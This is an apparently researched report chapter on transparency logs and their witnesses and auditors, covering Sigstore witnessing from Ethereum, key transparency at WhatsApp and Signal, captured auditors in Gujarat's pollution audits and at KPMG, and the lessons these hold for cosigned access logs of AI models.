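In *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, Zhou (2024) tried to avoid depending on a short list of witnesses. Zhou worried that an attacker who controlled a client's network could block every honest witness, or that a government could force the required witnesses to comply.

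Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain by agreeing on each change. It can also run smart contracts, programs whose results those computers all check. Zhou wrote one that does a witness's job:

1. Someone sends the contract Rekor's latest checkpoint, with Sigstore's signature and a consistency proof from the previous checkpoint.
2. The contract verifies both and records the new checkpoint. It runs on Scroll, a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum.
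3. Scroll sends Ethereum a hash of its current state, with a cryptographic proof that it computed the state correctly.
4. Ethereum's validators, the computers that approve changes, check and record the result.

To verify a Rekor entry, a client obtains the hash of Ethereum's current state from the network. It then collects proofs that link this hash to Scroll's state, then to the recorded checkpoint, and finally to the entry. The client can get these proofs from untrusted servers, because a false proof won't produce the right hash.

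Like any honest witness, the contract accepts only one branch of a fork. The operator would have to deceive at least one client about Ethereum's state to show two clients different histories.

Zhou says Scroll was 20 to 100 times cheaper than using Ethereum directly, but doesn't give a price per checkpoint. Each checkpoint covers every earlier entry, so the total cost depends on how often someone submits one. Submitting one every two seconds, as often as Rekor v2 publishes them, would take 43,200 submissions a day. Submitting one an hour would take 24, but signers might wait an hour before anyone could verify a new entry this way.

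The client no longer has to trust named witnesses, but it now depends on:

- **Ethereum's validators.** Zhou counted 1,060,822 in August 2024. One organisation can run thousands of them, so the number of independent parties is much smaller.
- **Scroll and the contracts.** A bug in Scroll's proof system or in one of the contracts could let a false checkpoint through. If anyone has the power to change these programs, the client must trust them too.
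- **A starting point.** The project's code, which losfair, in *rekor-evm*, published on GitHub, needs a trusted checkpoint of Ethereum's own chain. A new client therefore still has to get its first checkpoint from somebody it trusts.
- **Whoever submits the checkpoints.** They can't forge one without Rekor's key, but if they stop paying for submissions, clients can't verify new entries.

The client also needs a connection to fetch Ethereum's current state. An attacker who controls the client's network can't easily forge that state but can block it, and the client must then either refuse the software or accept it unchecked. Cosignatures from ordinary witnesses don't have this problem.

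## WhatsApp and Signal, whose logs have one to three auditors

WhatsApp and Signal are the deployed systems closest to an access log that only a regulator and one or two auditors can check. WhatsApp has had one outside auditor sign its log since September 2024. Signal has two outside auditors and a third that it runs itself, and its messaging app requires outside signatures. The go command, by contrast, accepts checkpoints that no outsider has signed, and Sigstore's ordinary clients apparently do too.

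### A log of encryption keys

Both logs record which encryption key belongs to which account, which is called key transparency. When Bob writes to Alice for the first time, his app asks the messaging company's server for her public key and encrypts the message with it. The server could instead send him the key of an eavesdropper, Mallory, who could read each message, encrypt it again with Alice's real key and pass it on without Alice or Bob noticing. Key transparency requires the company to record every key in an append-only log. Bob's app checks that the key it received is in the log, and Alice's app checks that the log lists only her own keys under her account.

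In the older protection, Alice and Bob compare a long number or scan a code on each other's phones. WhatsApp (2023) points out in a technical white paper that they must do this again after every key change, and that the work grows with the square of a group's size. A group of fifty people has 1,225 pairs to check.

Alice's phone can't download every key change by every user, so key transparency adds an index. Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, compares Signal's log to a ledger in which each page has an alphabetical index of everyone listed up to that point. To find the page where Alice first appears, Bob checks the middle page's index, discards the half of the ledger that can't contain that page, and repeats the process on the rest. In a ledger of a billion pages, he checks at most 30. Alice follows the same route, so she inspects the pages that Bob will rely on.

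A split view would defeat both checks, because Alice would find her real key and Bob would find Mallory's. In the IETF draft *Key Transparency Architecture*, McMillion (2026) lists outside signatures and gossip as remedies, but warns that gossip works only if the comparisons eventually connect everybody. A user can also request the checkpoint again over an anonymous connection, so that the operator doesn't know which version to send.

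WhatsApp and Signal chose signatures from outside auditors. Signal's app also looks up keys without logging in to an account, which makes it harder to target one person with a false version of the log, though a network address might still identify the user.

### What Cloudflare checks for WhatsApp

WhatsApp adds key changes to its directory in batches. Each batch produces a new version of the tree, which WhatsApp calls an epoch, and the epoch's number and root hash do the work of a checkpoint. The auditor is Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that also runs certificate logs. Meunier and Galicer, in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*, describe the procedure:

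1. WhatsApp sends Cloudflare the new epoch's number, the previous root hash and the new one.
2. Cloudflare checks that the number follows the last one and that it has not already signed a different root for that number. It then adds the time and signs.
3. Later, Cloudflare downloads the changes in the epoch and verifies that they turn the old tree into the new one without removing anything. If they do, it marks the epoch as verified.

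Cloudflare separates the second and third steps because rebuilding a large part of the tree takes much more computation than checking a number. Unlike a C2SP witness, Cloudflare signs before checking consistency, so its signature shows only that WhatsApp has committed to one root for that epoch. The root might still belong to a tree with entries missing, and anyone who wants to rule that out has to wait for the later check.

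Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) introduced a dashboard in February that lists the last signed epoch and the last verified epoch separately. The dashboard also covers Messenger, whose log uses the same software library and auditor as WhatsApp's, according to Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025).

Cloudflare is WhatsApp's only appointed outside auditor, but other outsiders can repeat the third step. WhatsApp puts the proofs in public storage where nobody can change or delete them for five years, and Cloudflare provides a free command-line tool for checking them.

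### Whether WhatsApp's app requires Cloudflare's signature

When a user opens a contact's encryption page, the WhatsApp app requests two proofs, one for the contact's key and one for the user's own. It computes the root hash from each proof and checks that hash's signature with a public key built into the app. According to the 2023 white paper, that key belongs to WhatsApp.

This check can stop an intruder who controls WhatsApp's servers without having the signing key, but not WhatsApp itself, which could sign one root for Bob and another for everyone else. Cloudflare began its audit 13 months after the white paper, so the app may have changed by then. But neither company, in its account of the audit, describes the app as rejecting a root that Cloudflare hasn't signed. Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor*, the documentation for the service, goes no further than saying that a log "can then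 distribute these signatures to its end-users".

Suppose that the app still checks only WhatsApp's signature. WhatsApp could send Cloudflare the honest root for epoch 500,000 and send Bob a false root for the same epoch. Cloudflare would verify and sign the honest epoch, and the dashboard would show no problem, but Bob's app would accept Mallory's key from a tree that Cloudflare never audited.

The signature would still be useful if somebody obtained the root hash from Bob's phone. They could look up epoch 500,000 in Cloudflare's public records, find a different root, and have two conflicting signed statements. This is much easier than finding another user to compare with, but somebody would have to suspect a problem and extract the hash from the phone, and the app gives Bob no reason to do so.

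### When WhatsApp's log stopped updating

At the 2025 Real World Crypto conference, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi presented *Auditing Key Transparency*, an unusually frank account of the first months of auditing WhatsApp's log. Galicer and Meunier work for Cloudflare, and Lewi works for WhatsApp's parent company, Meta. The log was supposed to publish a new epoch every 30 seconds, but it sometimes failed to, and Cloudflare's signing stopped until the incident was over.

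Users kept changing phones and reinstalling the app during these incidents, so key changes piled up. When the log restarted, its epochs were larger than usual and the proofs were six times their usual size. This exceeded the system's initial capacity, and verification took longer. Galicer and colleagues added that neither the log nor the auditor was corrupted.

These were ordinary faults, but a dishonest operator could exploit the same sequence. An AI developer could pause its access log, let people keep using the model, and then release a large batch of entries. Its auditors would be slowest when they had the most to check. An auditor would also struggle to tell a pause from an attempt to withhold new checkpoints from it while sending them to others, and a sole auditor has no other auditor to ask whether the log is still growing.

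Galicer and colleagues also prepared a slide on what to do if the log became corrupted. WhatsApp would restore a backup and restart from the last good state, or from nothing. It would discuss the problem with the auditor, which would set up a separate record for the new log. WhatsApp would then announce what had happened and release a new version of the app.

Cloudflare's interface lets an operator replace a log. The operator can mark the old log as disabled, which makes Cloudflare's record of it read-only, and Cloudflare can start signing the replacement from a root that the operator supplies. Any working service needs such a procedure, but it also offers a way around the append-only rule, because no consistency proof has to connect the two logs. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), McMillion's IETF draft, has a stricter procedure. It requires that everyone receive the same final size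 and root hash for the old log, and that account owners check that the operator copied their entries correctly. An access log would need a similar rule, because otherwise its operator could avoid an awkward question by reporting a disk failure and replacing the log.

### Why there are not more auditors

Galicer and colleagues gave three reasons why so few organisations audit such logs:

- **Expertise.** Key transparency is new, and not enough people understand what it guarantees with and without an auditor.
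- **Incompatible designs.** Several kinds of log exist, and the IETF is still working on a standard, so an auditor may need different software for each service.
- **Scale.** A log with billions of users is expensive to audit, or takes too long on an ordinary computer.

The last reason matters much less for an access log. Even a large AI developer has far fewer employees than WhatsApp has users, so a log of internal use alone would be small enough to check on a laptop. The shortage of expertise and the lack of a standard would probably be worse, because an access log's auditors would have no existing software to copy.

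WhatsApp's case suggests another reason. If the app doesn't require an auditor's signature, a second auditor would have to pay for all this computing without changing what any phone accepts.

### Signal's rule of three signatures

Signal introduced automatic key verification in August 2026, and its app does require the signatures. Yen names Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits as the auditors. Trail of Bits lists a third, which Signal operates, and says the app requires each checkpoint to belong to a history that all three have endorsed within the last seven days. Otherwise the app displays a warning and automatic verification fails.

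This is a 3-of-3 policy that allows for delay. The newest checkpoint needs no signatures of its own if it extends an earlier checkpoint that all three auditors signed during the past week. Auditors can therefore work without slowing down the log.

To keep two histories going for longer than a week, Signal would need every auditor to sign both:

| Who is dishonest | Can they maintain a split view for longer than a week without a warning? | Who prevents it? |
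|---|---|---|
| Signal's server | No | All three auditors |
| Signal's server and Signal's auditor | No | Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |
| Signal's server, Signal's auditor and Cloudflare | No | Trail of Bits |
| Signal's server, Signal's auditor and Trail of Bits | No | Cloudflare |
| Signal's server and all three auditors | Yes | Nobody |

Signal's own auditor adds no protection if Signal is the attacker, because Signal controls what it signs. Against that attacker, the policy is effectively 2-of-2, relying on Cloudflare and Trail of Bits. Signal's auditor is useful against an intruder or a rogue employee who controls the log but can't reach the auditor's signing key. How useful it is depends on how well Signal isolates the auditor from the log.

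Requiring all three signatures makes it harder for Signal to fork the log. McMillion's draft lets several outside organisations act as one auditor if at least a majority of them sign, so two of the three signatures would be enough. Signal could then fork the log by having its own auditor sign both versions, just as Geomys could with Valsorda's keyserver.

The drawback of requiring all three auditors to sign is that any one of them can stop the system by refusing. Signal's *key-transparency-auditor*, a reference program that other auditors can use, stops returning signatures when it finds an inconsistent update. If a refusal lasted more than seven days, automatic verification would fail for everyone, so Signal couldn't hide it.

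If Signal shows the false history only to Bob, however, an honest auditor has no reason to refuse to sign, because it still receives the public history. Bob's false history lacks new signatures, so only his app displays a warning.

### How long the split could last

Suppose all three auditors sign a checkpoint at noon on a Monday. A minute later, Signal starts a second branch that lists Mallory's key as Alice's, and shows it only to Bob. This branch extends the signed checkpoint, so Bob's app accepts it. Honest auditors sign later checkpoints only on the public branch. At noon the following Monday, the latest auditor signatures on Bob's branch are seven days old, and his app will soon start warning him.

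Trail of Bits also gives one week as the longest a split view can last before warnings appear. Mallory could read everything Bob sent to Alice in that time.

Signal couldn't avoid the warning by returning Bob to the public branch on the sixth day. If his app remembers its last checkpoint, it will reject that branch, as the go command would. McMillion's design requires the app to remember it, but Signal built its log from an earlier version of the draft and made its own changes.

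If Bob reinstalls the app on the sixth day, though, his phone may lose the only checkpoint that could expose the fork. The IETF draft therefore recommends that the longest permitted delay be much shorter than the usual time between such losses. A week is short compared with how long most people keep a phone, but that is less reassuring if the attacker can persuade Bob to reinstall the app or break it so that he has to.

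The window could be shorter. Signal's reference auditor fetches updates every minute and signs once an hour by default, so such an auditor would have to miss 168 signatures in a row before the app showed a warning. A one-day window would limit a split view to a day, but any auditor that was offline for a day would trigger warnings for all users. After WhatsApp's experience, it is understandable that Signal allowed more time.

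The warning is weak. According to Trail of Bits, it reads "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device", and the feature can be unavailable for other reasons. Signal's help page *What is Automatic Key Verification?* lists a wrong clock setting and a contact's new phone number among the causes. It also says that a missing or changing status doesn't indicate a compromised chat, which is sensible guidance for nearly all readers but would mislead Bob.

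Bob can also keep sending messages after verification fails. The seven days therefore limit only how long the fork can last without a warning, and Mallory can keep reading while Bob ignores the warning. The gate in front of an AI model could instead stay closed without recent signatures. That would end the split once the last signatures expired, but an auditor that stopped signing for a week could lock the developer out of its own model.

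### How independent the auditors are

Trail of Bits wrote its auditor, *signal-auditor* (2025), from scratch in Rust, using the specification. Signal's reference program is in Java, and a bug that made one program accept a faulty tree would probably not be in the other. WhatsApp has less of this protection because Cloudflare verifies WhatsApp's tree with Meta's own open-source library, so a flaw in that library could cause both the log and its auditor to miss the same error.

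Nobody pays Trail of Bits for the audit, so Signal can't threaten to withhold a fee, one of the pressures that have corrupted auditors in other industries. But Trail of Bits sells security work, and its announcement invites organisations that want key transparency to contact it. It therefore gains some publicity and may have an interest in good relations with the industry. It could also stop an unpaid audit more easily than one under contract, and automatic verification would fail a week after it stopped.

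Trail of Bits has published its public key and promised to update its announcement if it changes its signing policy, replaces the key or resets the auditor's state. After a reset, an auditor might sign either side of a fork, as Google's development witness might, but public notice would at least let outsiders ask why the auditor was reset.

WhatsApp, Messenger and Signal share one outside auditor, Cloudflare. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* raises the concern that one company now checks the keys of the two largest encrypted messaging platforms, and answers that Trail of Bits would still protect users if Cloudflare could no longer be trusted. That is true for Signal, but WhatsApp and Messenger have no second auditor, so anyone who took control of Cloudflare would control their only appointed auditor.

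Since 2022, Cloudflare has also held the hash of the code that WhatsApp sends to web browsers, and a browser extension checks the code against that hash. Users of the extension therefore depend on the same company to verify both the code and WhatsApp's key log.

The three organisations behind Signal's auditors all have their headquarters in the United States. Their separate software and finances would give little protection against a government that could put legal pressure on all three. An access log whose regulator and auditors were all in one country would have the same weakness, and that country's government might well be the developer's ally.

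### What the auditors cannot see

Signal scrambles phone numbers and usernames with a keyed function before logging them, and it hides users' public keys in a similar way. WhatsApp also gives its auditor only hashes. According to the IETF draft, an auditor can learn how many changes the operator made, in what order and roughly when. It can't tell whether a change came from a new or existing user. It also can't tell whether the change was real, because an operator may add fake entries to disguise how busy the service is.

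An auditor therefore can't recognise a false key. If Signal's server replaced Alice's key with Mallory's in the single public log, the change would look as if Alice had bought a new phone. All three auditors would correctly sign it, because nobody had removed an entry or forked the log. In the terms used for other logs, the auditors are witnesses, not monitors, although Galicer and colleagues call one of Cloudflare's tasks monitoring.

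Users are the monitors. Signal's app regularly looks up its owner's phone number and username and checks that the keys are correct. If Alice's app finds Mallory's key in place of her own, she can warn Bob through another channel.

Alice's check isn't enough by itself, because Mallory could try to hide the attack. Suppose Mallory's key enters the log at 2 pm, Bob's app fetches it at 2:05, and the server restores Alice's key at 2:30. If Alice's app checks only her current key at 6 pm, it finds the right one. Yen therefore wants Bob to look Alice up again later. If he does, he will see that her key has changed since 2:05. An honest change would look the same to him, so he has to ask Alice whether she really switched phones.

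Signal automates the account owner's key check but not the contact's. To check Alice's key, Bob has to open her safety number screen and tap a button, which works only if his app has her current phone number. People who met through usernames alone must compare safety numbers by hand. Users can turn the feature off if they would rather not rely on Signal and its auditors. The check doesn't help if a thief takes over Alice's account, because the thief's key is then the account's key.

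WhatsApp's version was weaker when the company published the white paper. The app looked up the user's own key only when the user opened a contact's details, and it didn't yet check the history of past keys. If WhatsApp had substituted a false key and restored the real one between two lookups, the user might not have noticed.

This division of labour works because a false entry harms the person it names. Alice knows which phones she owns and wants to know if a key listed under her name isn't hers. In an access log, an employee might notice a session that somebody else started from their account. But an executive who misused the model would find an accurate record of it under their own name and have good reason not to report it. If the auditors saw only hashes, nobody else could object. Signal loses little by hiding entries from its auditors because its users check their own, but an access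 log has to let some outsider read the entries.

### Gossip inside ordinary messages

In *Signal and Ready to MINGLE*, Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul (2026) object to relying on a few auditors to detect split views, because someone could pressure or compromise the auditors, or they might not audit continuously. In their alternative, MINGLE, users' phones compare what they have seen.

MINGLE attaches a short commitment to some of the messages people already send. The commitment identifies the version of the log that the sender's app has seen. The app adds it before encrypting the message, so the server can't tell which messages carry one. The recipient's app compares the commitment with its own history of the log. If the two conflict, they provide evidence that anyone can verify.

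The server delivers all the messages, so it could try to keep the two sides apart, but it can't drop only the messages that carry commitments. To maintain a split view, it would have to permanently block every message between Bob and anyone on the public branch, and Bob would soon notice that his friends had stopped answering.

Fasllija and colleagues built a prototype in Signal's Android app and tested it with Signal's own log software. It added 119 bytes to each message that carried a commitment and changed nothing on the screen. They also simulated a service with 12,000 clients, where only 20% of clients took part and about 5% of messages carried commitments. The system produced evidence of a targeted split view within about five minutes.

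If participants were spread at random, both people would be taking part in only 4% of conversations, and about one message in 500 would lead to a comparison. Detection can still be fast because there are so many messages. Somebody who writes to two relatives once a week would have to wait much longer, and the result comes from simulated traffic, not a deployed service.

MINGLE's main limit is trust on first use, which it shares with the go command. If the split begins when Bob registers, MINGLE won't detect it immediately. If Mallory has also substituted her key for each of his friends' keys from the start, she can decrypt his messages and change the commitments inside them. The false history remains in Bob's app, so one genuine exchange with someone on the public branch would still expose it later.

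*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) examines this difficulty more formally. Users who gossip through the operator's server need each other's authentic keys to trust the messages, but they get those keys from the log they are trying to check. When Alice loses her phone and creates a new key, the server can give her friends a false key for her and give her false keys for them. The paper concludes that no protocol can prevent this if people communicate only through the server.

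Fortress therefore requires Alice to contact one friend outside the system after each reset, for example by scanning a code on the friend's phone. Her other contacts accept the new key only after a majority of her contacts have confirmed it. This prevents a single compromised friend from introducing a false key, which would be possible if each person vouched for the next. The confirmations can travel through the server because each user signs the root hash they received, and matching roots mean that two users have the same key for Alice.

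Many of Alice's contacts don't know each other, so the system also introduces contacts of contacts, who exchange signed roots through the server. Kucherenko and colleagues prove that if the attacker doesn't compromise users too close together in the network, either all honest users see the same data or at least one gets public proof that the server cheated. The proof assumes that everyone is online in every round, which no messaging service can guarantee, and they don't present the protocol as ready to deploy.

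A regulator and two auditors could authenticate each other's public keys by exchanging them in person once, and again whenever one of them replaced a key. They could then send each other signed checkpoints over connections that the AI developer doesn't control. In MINGLE, thousands of phones compare logs as a by-product of conversation, and the server's operator can't tell which conversation will expose a split view. Three organisations wouldn't have that traffic, so they would have to schedule their comparisons, and any of them could skip one.

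## Captured auditors in Gujarat's pollution inspections and at KPMG

A 3-of-4 policy withstands one dishonest witness, but whoever writes the policy has to guess how many of the four will be dishonest. Industries with a longer history of auditing offer some evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers measured how often pollution auditors filed false readings, then changed the arrangement that rewarded false reporting. In the United States, the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect.

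### Auditors hired by the plants they measured

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat that are likely to pollute heavily have had to send a yearly audit to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

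Audit teams in Gujarat needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. Despite these apparently strict rules, some auditors were probably inventing readings, because plants paid too little for proper audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

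The researchers and the Board ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
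4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at a sample of plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
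|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors under the old rules favoured numbers in this range, which made a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean.

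The colleges found that about 44% of all readings under the old rules were over the limit. If auditors rarely reported a clean plant as over the limit, they hid about two-thirds of violations under the old rules and about one in seven under the new rules.

Plants responded to the new rules by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules, a difference that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% cut in emissions. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

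Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The Board usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so other plants had less to fear from an accurate report. Honest audits of an access log would also have little effect if nobody acted on the findings.

### The same firms under both sets of rules

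Nine of 42 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the first year, and 15 of 34 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on attracting more honest firms.

This comparison does not account for differences in how much the plants actually polluted. When Duflo and colleagues corrected for that using the colleges' measurements, the result pointed the same way but was less certain (p = 0.12).

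In Gujarat, an audit firm's honesty depended heavily on who appointed it, who paid it and whether anyone checked its work. The old rules also gave every firm the same reason to be lenient. An AI developer that chose and paid all its auditors would create a similar incentive, and the number of dishonest auditors could then approach the total. It may therefore not be safe to choose a log's witnesses by reputation and assume that at most one will be dishonest.

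### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes one at a time, and they argue that some would not work alone:

- With higher pay but no rechecks, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it to the plant.
- With rechecks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business.
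- With random assignment but a fee too low to cover the measurements, auditors would still have a reason to skip them.

The evidence for two of the changes is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so something else could have caused the jump. They also found tentative signs that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at plants under the old rules.

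Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the study, reports that the Board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. Random assignment and fixed fees began in 2015, but the on-site rechecks had not started by 2019. Software now assigns the auditors, so according to J-PAL, neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff can choose who audits a plant. That is a real safeguard, but the 80% fall in false reports came from a package that included rechecks, so it doesn't measure how well Gujarat's version works.

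India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. They require random assignment but leave fees to later guidelines. Under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits assigned by the "project proponent", the company under audit. It isn't clear how this fits with random assignment.

The researchers measured the results for only two years. They warned that the effect might fade if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors. Something similar happened at KPMG.

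### How KPMG learned which audits its regulator would inspect

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of American public companies. It inspects some of each firm's audits and keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined.

KPMG set out to improve its results. SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission whose facts KPMG admitted, describes how senior staff cheated in three successive years:

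- **2015.** KPMG hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Sweet brought confidential files with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. He testified that David Middendorf, who led KPMG's audit quality group, told him on his second day to remember where his "paycheck came from". Sweet gave his superiors the list. KPMG had already locked nearly all the audit files, and the SEC found no sign that anyone changed them, but partners used the information to prepare for inspectors' questions.
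- **2016.** Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader, was angry about missing a promotion. On 28 March, he phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read her the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its reports on these audits, but the rules allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. Its staff reviewed and revised the papers for seven banks. To hide the reason, they told colleagues that the work was part of a routine programme covering 35.
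- **2017.** Wada passed on a preliminary list in January and a final list of 47 audits in February. When Sweet warned one KPMG partner about an inspection, she suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB before anyone had changed the relevant papers.

In its 2016 inspections, the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG checked banks' general reserves for bad loans, an area where KPMG had often done badly. It picked out two of the seven banks' audits as examples of good work. After learning of the leak, it inspected the audits of ten other banks and found problems with the loan-reserve work in six. The comparison is not exact because the banks were different, but it strongly suggests that the warning produced much of the improvement.

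On 17 June 2019, the SEC censured KPMG and ordered it to pay a $50 million penalty. KPMG also had to pay for an independent consultant, whom it couldn't dismiss without SEC staff approval. The consultant couldn't accept other work from KPMG until two years after the job ended. These terms kept KPMG from controlling the consultant through payment, as Gujarat's plants had controlled their auditors.

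The penalty also covered cheating on KPMG's internal training exams. Some staff had lowered the pass mark by editing a number in the exam's web link. The gate's witness policy needs protection from the same kind of edit.

The criminal cases ultimately failed. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019 but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. In a July 2023 *Motion Information Statement* filed with the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, prosecutors conceded that under later court decisions the inspection lists did not count as the "property" that the wire fraud law requires. The court let them drop the case that December, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*.

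Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that courts also threw out the convictions of Holder, Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty. Holder had already served eight months in prison. The reversals were based on the meaning of "property", not on any doubt that the leaks had happened. The regulator of an access log therefore couldn't rely on the wire fraud law to deter its staff from leaking inspection plans.

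### When the regulator and the auditor fail together

Suppose the gate requires cosignatures from a regulator and one auditor, and each has a 5% chance of being captured. Capturing both would allow a fork. If the two captures are independent, the chance of both is 0.25%. But if capturing the auditor raises the regulator's chance of capture to 40%, the chance of both is 2%, eight times as high.

The KPMG case shows how such a link can form. KPMG hired people from its regulator, the PCAOB, and one of them still had a friend there who was unhappy at work. Nobody at the top had to cooperate. People who can audit access to frontier models will probably be scarce too, so a regulator, its auditors and the developers may often hire from one another.

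The KPMG case is weaker evidence about witnessing. Wada leaked information but did not sign a false statement on the PCAOB's behalf. KPMG's staff were protecting their own firm's inspection results, not helping a client hide something. Advance notice would be useless against a witness, because a witness checks every checkpoint it signs and has no secret sample to leak. A dishonest employee would need access to the witness's signing key to fork the log.

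If a monitor read only some of the entries, a developer that knew in advance which sessions it would examine could prepare explanations for them, much as KPMG's partners prepared for questions.

An append-only log would have made one part of the cheating harder. KPMG's staff could quietly revise the bank files because no outsider held a hash of them from the day KPMG issued its reports. A cosigned checkpoint from that day would have let the PCAOB detect later changes, though it would still have had to separate improper changes from permitted ones. KPMG now locks its files within two business days instead of 45 days. Session records in an access log could be revised in a similar way until a cosigned checkpoint includes them.

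### Misconduct that leaves proof

Suppose a captured auditor of the four-entry log cosigns (4, R4) for the gate and (4, R4*) for the regulator. Anyone who obtains both checkpoints can check the auditor's signatures and see that the roots differ. They don't need to trust whoever found the checkpoints, have the auditor's cooperation, or have permission to read the entries.

Now suppose the auditor signs only (4, R4), reads the entry about the executive's late-night session and reports nothing. The log has one history and the signature is correct. The log looks the same whether the auditor took a bribe, believed a false explanation or missed the entry.

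Research on distributed systems makes a similar distinction. *LØ* (2023), a design for holding blockchain participants to account, separates "exposures", which are verifiable proof of misbehaviour, from "suspicions", which arise when someone fails to answer a request. *Multimmit* (2026), a protocol for ordering transactions, treats two conflicting signed statements as provable misconduct but classes omission as "not even attributable", because outsiders can't tell it from slowness.

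For an auditor of an access log, the possibilities look like this:

| What the auditor does | What it leaves behind | What outsiders can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Cosigns two conflicting checkpoints | Two signatures | That the auditor's key signed both |
| Stops cosigning | A gap in the signatures | That signatures are missing, but not why |
| Reads a bad entry and reports nothing | Nothing beyond its normal signatures | Nothing about the auditor without other evidence |
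| Tells the developer which entries it will examine | Nothing in the log | Nothing unless someone talks or investigators find messages |

Misconduct is easier to punish when there is proof of it. Some blockchains hold deposits from the participants who approve new blocks and confiscate them from anyone who signs two conflicting blocks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of one such family of blockchains, Tendermint, explains that after this kind of fork the system can identify double-signers who together hold more than a third of the voting power, without falsely accusing anyone. Assigning blame for a stalled system is harder because participants must keep broadcasting extra signed records, and the method depends on assumptions about how long messages can take.

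An auditor could post a similar deposit and forfeit it for signing both sides of a fork. But nobody could tell from the two signatures alone whether the auditor was corrupt, had its key stolen, or had run two servers that didn't share their records. Somebody would also have to bring the two checkpoints together.

These methods cannot detect an auditor that ignores a bad entry. *The Fault Detection Problem* shows that a general detector can work for only two classes of fault: commission, such as sending a forbidden message, and omission, such as failing to send a required one. An auditor that overlooks the executive's session may commit neither fault, because it can still send every required signature on time.

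The rules could require the auditor to sign a verdict on each batch of entries, like the second signature that Syta and colleagues suggested for slow checks. If the session later caused a scandal, investigators could prove that the auditor had approved it, but not that the auditor had known it was improper.

Gujarat's rechecks detected dishonesty without this kind of proof. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so a single mismatch between an auditor's reading and a college's was weak evidence of dishonesty, but a long series of mismatches that all favoured the plants was much harder to explain innocently.

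Randomly rechecking an auditor's verdicts works poorly against rare cheating, as does Chrome's sampling of certificates. If a regulator rechecks a random 20% of verdicts, a single false one has an 80% chance of not being rechecked, and a captured auditor of an access log might need to ignore only one session.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist Rahman, in which the person who hires a checker secretly changes something to see whether the checker reports it. A regulator could adapt this by arranging harmless sessions that look like misuse and counting how many the auditor reports. This works only if the auditor can't tell the arranged sessions from real misuse, so a leak like Wada's phone call would defeat it.

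## AI logs that outsiders check today

No AI developer is publicly known to run an access log that outside witnesses cosign. Anyone can inspect Apple's log of the software on its AI servers, but the log doesn't record who used the servers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has studied detailed records of what OpenAI's models did, but OpenAI selected and supplied those records.

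### What an Apple device checks before it sends data

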